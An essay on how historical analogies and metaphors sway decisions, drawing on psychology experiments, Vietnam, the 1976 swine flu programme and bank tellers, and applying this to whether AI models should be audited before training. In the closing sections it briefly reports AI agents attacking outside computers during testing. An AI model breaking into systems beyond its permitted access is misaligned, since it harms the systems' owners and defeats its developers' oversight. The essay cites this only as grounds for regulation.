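The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether historical associations change decisions in *Seeing the past in the present* (1981). He asked 42 political science students to read about an invented crisis, in which an aggressive country threatened a small neighbour, and recommend what the United States should do. Gilovich varied details that should have made no difference. In one version, refugees fled in railway boxcars and officials held their briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In another, the refugees left in small boats and the hall was named after Dean Rusk, secretary of state during the Vietnam War. Students whose version recalled the Second World War favoured stronger intervention than those whose version recalled Vietnam.

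Gilovich found a similar effect among more experienced people. Fourteen sportswriters and 18 college football coaches rated invented players more highly when the descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional. These groups are very small, so the experiments are better evidence that irrelevant cues can affect judgment than of how large the effect is. The students also had nothing at stake and no colleagues to argue with them.

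Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, tested larger groups on real events. Participants first read a lesson about the Second World War, which said that either the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 or appeasement at Munich in 1938 had helped cause it. They then read an invented news article that described American policy towards Iran's nuclear programme as either conciliatory or uncompromising, and estimated how likely Iran was to seek a weapon. If the lesson influenced them, those who read about Munich should have expected conciliation to end badly, and those who read about Versailles should have expected this of an uncompromising policy.

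In the first two studies, of 132 Belgian students and 392 British adults, the lessons made no clear difference overall and seemed to affect only people who said they knew little about the news and Iran. Two further studies used other events and had mixed results. Across all four, the average effect was close to zero, at 0.08 standard deviations. Among people whose knowledge was one standard deviation below average, it was 0.24, enough to put a typical person in one group ahead of about 59 per cent of the other, instead of 50.

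### Crime as a beast or a virus

Even a single-word metaphor may affect a decision. *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reports an experiment in which 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city, and half that it was a virus "infecting" it. The crime figures were identical. When asked what the city should do, 74 per cent of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The others mostly proposed social reform, such as better schools.

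In a second experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky changed only one word in the opening sentence, and the gap was almost as wide. In a later experiment, they moved that sentence to the end of the paragraph, and the metaphor made no difference. Asking people to think of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without the metaphor had no effect either. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that readers use a metaphor to interpret what comes after it. For instance, the paragraph mentioned that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could suggest either poor guards or a poor immune system. In the four experiments that used a metaphor, only 3 to 15 per cent of participants named it as an influence, and most pointed to the crime figures.

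Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, reported that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of policies. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, repeated that version but added a neutral text that called crime a "problem". In two of their four experiments, they also asked for people's preferences before the reading as well as after. They found no effect of the metaphor in any experiment, including one with 1,026 participants. Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the text used. The original experiments could not have shown this because they had no neutral text or earlier measurement.

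Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that people had come to see one policy on the list differently. In 2011 people rated neighbourhood watch programmes as closer to enforcement, but by 2014 they rated them as closer to reform. When Thibodeau and Boroditsky reclassified that policy and combined the largest of the 2014 experiments with a new one of their own, 34.0 per cent of "beast" readers chose enforcement, compared with 29.6 per cent of "virus" readers. Under the old classification, the same data showed the opposite pattern.

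They had new ratings to justify the change, but a result that reverses when one answer is reclassified is fragile. Their next experiment is better evidence because it left that policy out and offered only two choices, more street patrols or better education. The metaphor shifted choices by about eight percentage points.

| Experiment | Where the metaphor appeared | Answers counted | Enforcement, "beast" | Enforcement, "virus" |
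|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011, first | Throughout the paragraph | 455 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011, second | One word at the start | 246 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011, fourth (what to investigate) | One word at the start | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011, fifth (what to investigate) | One word at the end | 172 | 31% | 36% |
| 2014, fourth (first choice, old classification) | One word at the start | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| 2015, second | One word at the start | 521 | 61% | 53% |

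A metaphor probably affects what people choose, but much less than the first experiments suggested. In 2011 Thibodeau and Boroditsky pointed out that the metaphor had moved opinion more than political party did. In 2015 party had the larger effect, with 71 per cent of Republicans and 49 per cent of Democrats choosing patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the difference the metaphor made.

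### Does it matter what people call AI?

Researchers at Stanford asked a representative sample of Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and collected more than 12,000 answers over a year in 2023 and 2024. AIhub's *Review of "Exploring metaphors of AI"* (2025) reports that the answers shifted from impersonal, capable images such as a search engine to friendlier ones such as an assistant or a teacher. People who compared AI to a god or a brain were especially likely to trust it and want to use it. But participants chose their own metaphors, so their trust may have influenced the choice of metaphor rather than the reverse. Women trusted AI less than men did and older people trusted it more than younger people did, which also suggests that some of the differences in trust came from who was answering.

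An earlier experiment avoided this problem by assigning the metaphor. Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, had 260 people use a chatbot secretly run by human operators. The researchers introduced it with metaphors that implied different levels of competence, from very low (a toddler) to very high. The operators did not know which metaphor each user had seen. People rated the chatbot more highly when the metaphor had led them to expect less competence. In a separate study, people were more willing to try a system when its metaphor implied high competence. A company that calls its product an expert may therefore gain customers and then disappoint them. However, a voter who hears that AI is a race can't test that metaphor against experience, as someone who has used a chatbot can.

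Stone (2026), in *Narrative Frames*, repeats the warning that talk of an AI race encourages people to put speed before safety, but infers this from the meaning of "race" rather than measuring it. None of these studies tests whether people who hear AI described as a race, or as a nuclear weapon, support different rules for it. A fair test would give everyone the same facts about the United States and China, use the word "race" in only half the texts, and then ask about mandatory safety testing. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as small as the one found for crime in 2015, researchers would need about 660 people in each group.

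### Korea and the decision to fight in Vietnam

Experiments can isolate the effect of a word, but presidents take longer to decide than the students in those experiments, and they hear from people who disagree. Researchers also can't rerun a president's decision with a different analogy. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Khong therefore needed another way to tell whether American officials used the Korean War to think about Vietnam or merely to justify a decision they had already made.

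He first looked at where the analogy appeared. Officials who wanted only to persuade the public would have had little reason to mention Korea in secret, but declassified records show that officials often mentioned it in memoranda and private meetings. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because officials also have to persuade one another.

For his second, stricter test, Khong listed six things a decision maker can infer from an analogy: what kind of situation this is, what is at stake, what to do, whether it will work, whether it is right, and what could go wrong. He then worked out what the Korean War would have implied for Vietnam. In 1950 North Korea had invaded the South, American troops had saved it, and China had entered the war when those troops approached its border. An official who reasoned from Korea would see the fighting in South Vietnam as an invasion from the north and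 expect American troops to succeed, but would avoid anything that might bring China in.

In July 1965 President Johnson considered five options for Vietnam: bomb the North on a massive scale, withdraw, carry on with the forces already there, put the country on a war footing and call up the reserves, or send more troops without taking either of those steps. He chose the last, and announced on 28 July that the number of troops would rise from 75,000 to 125,000. The general wish to stop communism cannot explain this choice, because it would have justified the harsher options too. The analogy with the Korean War explains both why he chose to fight and why he limited the fighting. Khong argues that an analogy added only after the decision would be unlikely to match its details so closely.

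The match could have other causes. Johnson did not want a debate about the war to hold up his social programmes in Congress, and that alone could explain why he did not call up the reserves. China also bordered North Vietnam and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964, so officials could have feared Chinese intervention without thinking of Korea. Khong considered such explanations and thought they accounted for less of the decision, but he could not rule them out as an experiment could.

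That same October George Ball, the under secretary of state, had explained in a long memorandum why South Vietnam was not another Korea. In 1950 the United States had acted with the authority of the United Nations to defend a fairly stable government against an open invasion, whereas South Vietnam had a weak government and faced a rebellion. Ball thought the French defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. He did not persuade his colleagues. This may show how strongly Korea shaped their thinking, but they would also have ignored him if they had already decided to fight.

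### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976 influenza broke out among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. One of them, Private David Lewis, joined a night march while ill and died on 4 February. Laboratories found that he and several others had caught a virus resembling one that infected pigs. Nobody had a sample of the virus that killed about half a million Americans in 1918 and 1919, but people who had lived through that pandemic carried antibodies to the pig virus. Scientists therefore believed the two viruses were related and that most people under 50 had no protection.

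On 13 March David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population in a memorandum that mentioned the link to 1918. The health secretary, David Mathews, told the budget office that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. President Gerald Ford had little time to decide, because manufacturers grew the vaccine in hens' eggs and needed months to make enough for the autumn. On 24 March he announced that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate "every man, woman and child".

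Congress approved the money in April, but insurers refused to cover the manufacturers. That summer a mysterious pneumonia killed 29 people connected with an American Legion convention in Philadelphia, and many people suspected swine flu. Laboratories soon ruled it out, but Congress still passed a law in August that made the federal government responsible for injury claims.

Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people had the injection in about ten weeks. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. The government suspended the programme on 16 December. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused roughly one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated, or more than 400 in all. Some of these patients died. The government paid tens of millions of dollars in compensation. The virus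 did not spread beyond Fort Dix, and there was no epidemic.

Officials could not have known about the nerve disorder, because the vaccine trials involved only a few thousand people, too few to detect a risk of one in 100,000. But they knew by March that the virus had infected a couple of hundred recruits, that only one had died, and that nobody had found it outside the base. They also knew that doctors now had antibiotics for the bacterial pneumonia that had killed many of the victims in 1918. Over the summer, British researchers who infected volunteers reported only mild illness, and the southern hemisphere's winter passed without an outbreak.

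In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), a study of the decision written for the next health secretary, Richard Neustadt and the physician Harvey Fineberg found that the experts privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2 and 20 per cent, but nobody had asked them for a number. Even a small chance could have justified the programme if the pandemic would be like that of 1918. A 2 per cent chance of a million deaths is 20,000 expected deaths. For a pandemic like that of 1968, which killed about 100,000 Americans, the same 2 per cent would have meant 2,000. The choice of precedent therefore changed the expected deaths tenfold, as much as moving from the experts' lowest odds to their highest.

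Health officials had other reasons to act besides the analogy. In 1957 and 1968 most of the vaccine had arrived too late to be of much use, and they were determined to do better. It was not foolish to prepare. Russell Alexander, one of Sencer's advisers, had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer's side answered that influenza could spread across the country faster than anyone could distribute a stored vaccine. That objection was reasonable in March but much weaker by October, when there were still no new cases anywhere. However, the plan had not included a point at which officials would reconsider.

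### When a comparison matters most

Stone, citing earlier experiments, suggests that metaphors are most persuasive on complex, unfamiliar subjects. Ghilani and colleagues' results support this in part: knowing about the present situation seemed to protect people from a misleading lesson, but knowing about the past event made no difference. This may help explain why the Korean analogy misled American officials about Vietnam. Dean Rusk had been in charge of East Asian affairs at the State Department when the Korean War began, so he knew that case better than almost anyone, but he and his colleagues knew much less about Vietnam. Similarly, an expert on nuclear history may be no harder to mislead about AI than anyone else.

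Metaphors seem to influence people less when they already have firm opinions. In the 2011 crime experiments, Democrats and independents gave answers that matched the metaphor 63 per cent of the time, while Republicans did so 49 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Republicans were already more inclined to favour enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky also suggest a different explanation, that Republicans may be less open to new ideas. If firm opinions are the reason, metaphors will probably have less influence on AI policy as people take sides on it.

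There is less evidence about time pressure, because none of these experiments put people in a hurry. In 1976 officials had good reason to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, because eggs had to be ordered, but they used the same deadline to decide whether to inject it, which could have waited until the autumn. Johnson's advisers had months to consider Ball's objections and still preferred the analogy with Korea, so more time helps only if people use it to examine the case in front of them.

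An AI incident could combine all of these conditions. The officials on duty might have only hours to respond, understand little about the system and not have decided who was to blame. The crime experiments suggest that a comparison has more effect when it comes before the facts. An adviser who opened the briefing by calling the incident another Pearl Harbor could therefore influence how the officials understood the rest of it, while one who called it an industrial accident might lead them to phone the company first.

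## How do historical analogies mislead, and how can they be checked?

Historical analogies commonly mislead in five ways. The past event may not have happened as people tell it, or the account may stop before the outcome changed. Someone may have chosen only the cases that ended well, or treated a single case as a law. Or the new technology may be too fast, or too different in kind, for the old one to tell us much about it. Looking up the history will catch most of these errors, but judging whether AI is different in kind also requires knowing something about AI.

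### The Ottoman ban on printing

In November 2023 Omar Al Olama, the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, warned a conference in Abu Dhabi against overregulating the technology. In the story he told, reported by Hetzner (2023) in *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, calligraphers complained to the Ottoman sultan that the printing press would take their jobs. Religious scholars feared false copies of the Quran, and advisers suggested banning the machine until they had seen what it did to other societies. Sultan Selim I rejected printing in 1515, and the Middle East "banned it for 200 years". These fears of unemployment, misinformation and the unknown closely match those about AI.

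The Ottoman ban on printing may never have existed. Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traced the story to early modern Europe. Ottomans adopted it in the nineteenth century, and historians made it the standard account in the twentieth. Blair and Zeghal (2025), in *Kathryn Schwartz, Book Historian of the Modern Middle East*, write that only one European traveller had reported a ban, and that Schwartz studied the surviving official documents and concluded there never was one. In her own summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* (2023), she claims only that the sources now available do not support the idea. A decree could have been lost since 1515, but that possibility is a poor basis for policy.

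The story survived partly because it suited the people who told it. Europeans used it to explain why they thought the Ottomans inferior. Egyptian nationalists used it to present the arrival of printing in the nineteenth century as the start of a modern age.

Jewish printers were producing Hebrew books in Istanbul by the early sixteenth century. In 1727 Sultan Ahmed III allowed İbrahim Müteferrika to open a press for books in Turkish. Ayalon notes in *The Arabic Print Revolution* that the sultan's decree listed ten benefits of printing, yet printing in Turkish and Arabic did not begin in earnest until the following century. In *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition*, Başaran (2023) found that the supposed opponents of printing helped to run it. Three judges checked Müteferrika's books for errors, a senior religious scholar became the first director of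 the centralised state press in 1831, and calligraphers shaped the look of the printed page. Her evidence comes from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, so it cannot show what calligraphers wanted in 1515.

Without a ban, something else must explain why printing spread slowly. Copyists already supplied the market, few people could read, and Arabic script was expensive to set in type. The case then resembles the slow electrification of factories, and it suggests that people can take a century to adopt a technology even when their government permits and praises it. Regulation may have played some part, because the religious ruling of 1727 kept Müteferrika from printing books on Islamic law, theology, the sayings of the Prophet and commentary on the Quran, which were probably among the books most readers wanted.

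Al Olama's proposals depend very little on the ban. In 2023 he wanted officials to learn enough about AI to regulate it well, and governments to retrain workers or let them retire early. In July 2026 he told a United Nations meeting in Geneva that "the many" must have access to AI, and called for an independent judiciary so that institutions like the UN could shape AI's future, according to The National (2026).

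### Bank tellers after 2010

Vice President Vance reassures people about AI and jobs with the example of bank tellers. He told an interviewer, "We have more bank tellers today than we did when the ATM was created" (quoted in Oks, 2026, *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*). Economists had been telling the story for years, often with figures from *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015). Between 1988 and 2004, ATMs helped to reduce the number of tellers in a typical American urban branch from 20 to 13. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43 per cent. The tellers who remained handled less cash and spent more time selling loans and looking after small businesses.

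These figures support a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from them. A hundred branches with 20 tellers each employ 2,000 people, and 143 branches with 13 tellers each employ 1,859, or 7 per cent fewer. The new branches therefore explain why urban tellers did not disappear, but not why their number would have grown. Cash machines also account for only part of the increase in branches, because governments had loosened the rules on where banks could open them.

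Teller numbers were already falling when Bessen's article appeared. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* reports 339,200 jobs in 2025 and forecasts a 13 per cent fall by 2035.

| Year | All tellers | Full-time employees only |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | just under 300,000 | – |
| 2000 | – | 274,000 |
| 2006 | 608,000 | 308,000 |
| 2010 | 560,000 | 332,000 |
| 2016 | – | 235,000 |
| 2022 | – | 164,000 |
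| 2025 | 339,200 | – |
| 2035 (forecast) | 294,500 | – |

Oks blames the smartphone. Cash machines did some of a teller's tasks, but banks still needed branches, whereas banking apps gave customers little reason to visit one. The timing fits this explanation, since the Richmond Fed's count of American bank branches peaked at more than 90,000 around 2010 and has since fallen by roughly 20,000. Many customers probably also learned to manage without a branch because of the pandemic.

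Oks says Vance is wrong and that there are now "far fewer" bank tellers than when the cash machine arrived. But Oks's figures, which match FRED's *Employed full time* for 2010 and 2016, leave out part-time staff. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the total in 1970 at just under 300,000, so Vance was narrowly right if all tellers are counted. Vance's example still misleads, because the total has fallen by more than 40 per cent since 2006 and the American workforce has roughly doubled since 1970.

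Even official forecasters missed the fall in teller jobs. An edition of *Tellers* from the early 2010s, when there were 560,000 jobs, projected "little or no change". Updating a data series is therefore necessary but doesn't show what will happen next. A more useful check is to ask what the surviving jobs depend on. Teller jobs depended on customers coming to branches, so anyone tracking them could have watched branch visits instead of cash machines. Similarly, a translator who now corrects machine drafts depends on clients who still want a person to check the text.

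Some economists still find the comparison useful. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, describes AI and jobs as "still in an ATM phase". The word "phase" is apt because the one for bank tellers ended after about 35 years.

A data series can also mislead by starting at a convenient point. Bessen writes that power looms cut the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth by 98 per cent, yet the number of factory weavers grew and their wages eventually rose sharply. This is true, but a count of factory weavers leaves out the hand-loom weavers whom the factories ruined.

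### Lists of false alarms

Dossier's *The AI Moral Panic Will Pass, Just Like All The Other Ones* lists nine technologies that once frightened people: writing, the printing press, the bicycle, the telegraph, the Kodak camera, radio, television, video games, and the internet with social media. In the 1890s, people warned that cycling would disfigure riders with "bicycle face". The article concludes that history is "nearly one-sided" and that fears about AI will probably pass too.

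The list looks reassuring because it leaves out technologies that did lasting harm, such as leaded petrol and asbestos. In 1924 five workers died after making the lead additive at a refinery in New Jersey, and public-health scientists warned that exhaust fumes would poison people in cities. American companies stopped selling leaded petrol for about a year and then resumed, and the last country to sell it for cars did not stop until 2021. British factory inspectors reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was harmful, but Britain did not complete its ban until 1999.

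A long list of false alarms is little help in deciding whether to ignore the next alarm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 new technologies do serious, lasting harm, and that people panic about 15 of those 20 and about 40 of the 80 harmless ones. A writer could list 40 panics about harmless technologies. Yet a technology that caused a panic would have a 27 per cent chance of being harmful (15 in 55), compared with 11 per cent (5 in 45) for one that did not. To measure how well panics predict harm, someone would have to count both the harmful and the harmless technologies, with and without panics.

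In a 2013 report by the European Environment Agency, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment. They judged that in only four cases, including the swine flu programme of 1976, governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to be real. The true number may be higher, because the agency was arguing for precaution and scientists were still debating the risk in some of the other 84 cases.

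Alarm about a new technology may also be part of the reason it turned out well. Kodak's cheap cameras did let strangers photograph people without asking. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, cited "instantaneous photographs" when they argued for a legal right to privacy, and in 1903 New York banned the use of a person's picture in advertising without consent. A list of past panics that records only the alarm and the good outcome omits these legal responses.

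### Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves

Commentators often rely on one famous episode, usually the Manhattan Project or Asilomar, as Aidinoff and Kaiser complain in *We've Been Here Before*. Those who argue that researchers can govern dangerous work themselves usually cite Asilomar, where biologists agreed in 1975 on precautions for recombinant DNA research.

Two other cases from the same article count against this. Leo Szilard persuaded only some of his fellow physicists to stop publishing on nuclear fission. Their silence backfired when the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that articles on fission had become rare in an American journal and took this as confirmation that the subject was important. In medicine, government researchers in Tuskegee, Alabama, spent forty years observing Black men with syphilis without properly treating them. Other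 doctors knew about the study, but it ended only after a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Congress then required federally funded research on people to have approval from a local board that included someone to represent concerns from outside science.

Researchers restrained themselves in one of the three cases, and even there the city of Cambridge added its own rules. Aidinoff and Kaiser conclude that self-policing is "never enough", but that is a strong claim to base on a few episodes. The cases are better evidence about the conditions for restraint, such as the biologists' small field and public funding.

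### Too fast, or a different kind of thing

Brianna Rosen, who directs a programme on cyber policy at Oxford and used to work at the White House, warned in 2026 that past technological revolutions are poor guides to the speed and scale of AI. Cybernews' *We think we've seen tech revolutions before* concludes from her remarks that comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution gives people "a false sense of security". Rosen points out that experts disagree about whether anyone can make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and that governments know little about models that companies have not released.

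Some of this false comfort comes from bad history. The Industrial Revolution should not reassure anyone who knows what happened to the hand-loom weavers. The objection about speed is separate, and its importance depends on what has to keep up with the technology. Congress took 36 years after the first fatal steamboat explosion to pass an effective law, but it acted in response to disasters. If AI disasters came ten times as fast, the law might also come sooner. But training a safety inspector takes years however fast the technology changes, so a difference in speed weakens an analogy more when the analogy relies on inspectors.

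One objection is that AI differs in kind from earlier technologies because none of them could act on its own. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, write that the printing press amplified speech and electricity powered industry, but that some AI systems now exercise power themselves, for example by screening job applicants and approving loans. They do not claim that AI is a person. They call treating AI as a familiar kind of technology an "analogy trap". The European Union's AI Act, for instance, treats AI sometimes as a product, sometimes as infrastructure and sometimes as an intermediary like a social media platform, and each comparison brings its own rules. They propose an analogy of their own, borrowed from constitutional law, in which such systems are a fourth actor in society alongside people, states and companies, with checks and balances among the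 four.

When someone claims that a new technology is too different for historical comparisons, a common reply is that every new technology has looked unique to the people who first saw it. That is a good reason to distrust vague claims that history no longer applies, but a particular difference may still be important. Albert Einstein said in 1946 that the atom had changed everything except the way people think. He was largely right about war between great powers, although nuclear electricity turned out to be much more ordinary.

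A more productive question is which inferences a difference between cases weakens. Oks accepts that AI is unlike electricity or steam because it can "think and do things itself". He still expects a serious gap between what AI can do and its effect on the economy, because most work is organised around people. He thinks this gap will probably close faster than earlier ones did. If he is right, the electric factory remains a useful comparison for how firms change, but not for how long they take. It is also a poor comparison for deciding who is to blame when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers, because electric motors could not do that. And if AI can do research, past rates of invention are a doubtful guide to future ones, even if firms reorganise slowly.

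### Known, unclear, presumed

Richard Neustadt and Ernest May taught officials at Harvard a simple defence against bad analogies and described it in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Before discussing what to do, an official writes down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what is presumed. The official then lists how each past case that has come to mind resembles the present one and how it differs.

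The lists are useful because people tend to fill in missing facts from an analogy without noticing. In March 1976, American health officials knew that swine flu had killed one recruit. They only presumed that it would be as deadly as the 1918 influenza, and writing that presumption in its own column might have led someone to ask how likely it was.

Neustadt and May also recommended asking what new information would change the decision. They called this Alexander's question, after Russell Alexander, the adviser who had suggested storing the swine flu vaccine. Answering it in advance gives an official a reason to reconsider when the facts change, which nobody had in the autumn of 1976.

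The routine takes only a few minutes, but a list of differences does not show which of them are important, and a determined official can write one to suit a decision already made. Neustadt and May supported the method with case studies instead of experiments, so it is hard to know how much it improves decisions.

### Structured analogies

Some experimental evidence supports a related method, structured analogies. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people had made in eight real conflicts, such as a takeover bid and a pay dispute. Experts who simply gave their opinion were right 32 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

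Under the structured method, an expert lists past cases, rates how similar each is to the present case, and matches each past outcome to a possible outcome of the present case. Someone else then derives the forecast, for example by taking the outcome matched to the most similar case. Green and Armstrong found that these forecasts were right 46 per cent of the time, rising to 60 per cent among experts who could think of at least two cases and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate did not improve accuracy.

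Separating the ratings from the forecast probably helps because it gives an expert less opportunity to interpret the history to fit a conclusion they already favour. But forecasts with 46 per cent accuracy are still wrong more often than right. The 60 per cent figure is also hard to interpret, because people with direct experience of several similar cases may forecast better with any method. No one has direct experience of a case very close to advanced AI, so the accuracy of forecasts about it is more likely to be near 46 per cent than 60 per cent.

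The method predicts what people will do, which is only part of what a government needs to know. It could help estimate whether companies would comply with an audit rule, but not whether the rule's benefits would justify its cost.

### Which reference class?

A forecaster who uses a reference class replaces the single best match with a base rate from many comparable cases. Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied 258 large transport projects and found that rail projects cost about 45 per cent more than planned on average, bridges and tunnels 34 per cent more, and roads 20 per cent more. Someone budgeting for a railway tunnel could reasonably choose either of the first two figures, and on a project planned at £1 billion, the choice would change the expected cost by about £110 million.

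The range is much wider for AI. Suppose someone asks how soon Congress would pass a law after a serious AI accident. The *Moselle* explosion, the poisonous elixir of 1937 and thalidomide each led to a law in less than a year. But people remember those disasters partly because laws followed. Congress passed no safety law after the explosions on the *Aetna* and the *Helen McGregor*, and including them lowers the share of disasters that led to a law within a year to three in five. If the class consists of whole technologies and we count from the first deaths, steamboats took 36 years.

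There is no formula for choosing the right reference class. A narrow class contains cases that are more alike, but fewer of them, while a broad one may mix outcomes that had different causes. Forecasters can at least choose the class before they look at the outcomes, so they aren't tempted to pick one that gives the answer they want. They can also report the answer from each of several classes. The choice hardly matters if the answers agree, but if they range from three months to 36 years, the forecast has to include that range.

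### Should audits come before training?

Suppose a legislator wants to know whether the law should require companies to get an outside audit before training a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time. Neustadt and May's lists might begin like this.

| Known | Unclear | Presumed |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few companies can train such models | How well anyone can predict a model's abilities before training it | Auditors would be independent of the companies |
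| AI agents have attacked outside computers while developers were testing them | How much an audit would delay useful models | A failed audit would stop the training |
| The White House accord of September 2026 covers outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it | Whether developers abroad would follow similar rules | An audit would find the problems that matter |

The proposed audit would take place before training, when there is no finished model to test. The auditor could examine only how well the company secures its computers, how it would stop a training run that went wrong, and what its smaller or earlier models have done. The four histories below therefore support some kinds of audit more strongly than others.

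| Source case | Matched feature | Main disanalogy | Strength of the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Owners profit from a machine that can kill other people | Inspectors test a finished boiler in a standard way | Weak for an audit before training, strong for auditors whom the company does not choose or pay |
| Drugs | Buyers cannot judge the danger for themselves | The 1938 law controlled sale, after the company had made the drug | Weak before training, moderate before release |
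| Recombinant DNA | Harm can start in a laboratory, before there is a product | Biologists agreed on how to contain the risk, and many needed public money | Moderate for reviewing security and containment before training |
| Nuclear power | A few large, expensive projects, with mistakes that are hard to undo | Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour from its design | Moderate for approval in two stages, weak for judging a model from its plans |

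Recombinant DNA is the best match for an audit before training, because the 1976 guidelines applied before an experiment began. The AI break-ins showed that a system can cause harm while it is still being tested. Similarly, since the 1960s American companies have had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, though not before making the compound.

American nuclear regulators traditionally required one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. Similarly, a company might need one approval to train an AI model and another to release it. The nuclear case also shows that auditors can have conflicts of interest. Until Congress split it up in 1974, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which gave it a reason to be lenient, like the steamboat inspectors whose income came from boat owners.

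Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues doubt that nuclear- or drug-style testing suits AI, because it assumes that regulators can specify the risks in advance. Their objection is strongest against certifying a model's behaviour before the model exists. It is weaker against checking whether a company can stop a training run, since that precaution is useful even when nobody knows what will go wrong. They also cite the complaint that stricter drug rules after 1962 caused a "drug lag", in which patients waited longer for useful medicines. Auditing every AI model could cause similar delays, so legislators would need to limit audits to the few most capable models.

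The four cases support a review of the company's precautions before training and an independent test of the model before release, but they give little support to a full safety audit before training. Many people think regulation worked in all four cases, so the legislator should add one in which it failed. The American controls on encryption are the obvious choice, because they could not keep strong codes from determined users. An audit rule could fail in the same way if small groups could train dangerous models on ordinary equipment.

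The legislator can then use Alexander's question to decide what to watch. If researchers learned to predict a model's dangerous abilities reliably from its training plan, the nuclear comparison would be much stronger and a full audit before training would make more sense. If training became cheap enough for hundreds of groups, auditors could no longer find them all, and encryption would be the closer precedent.
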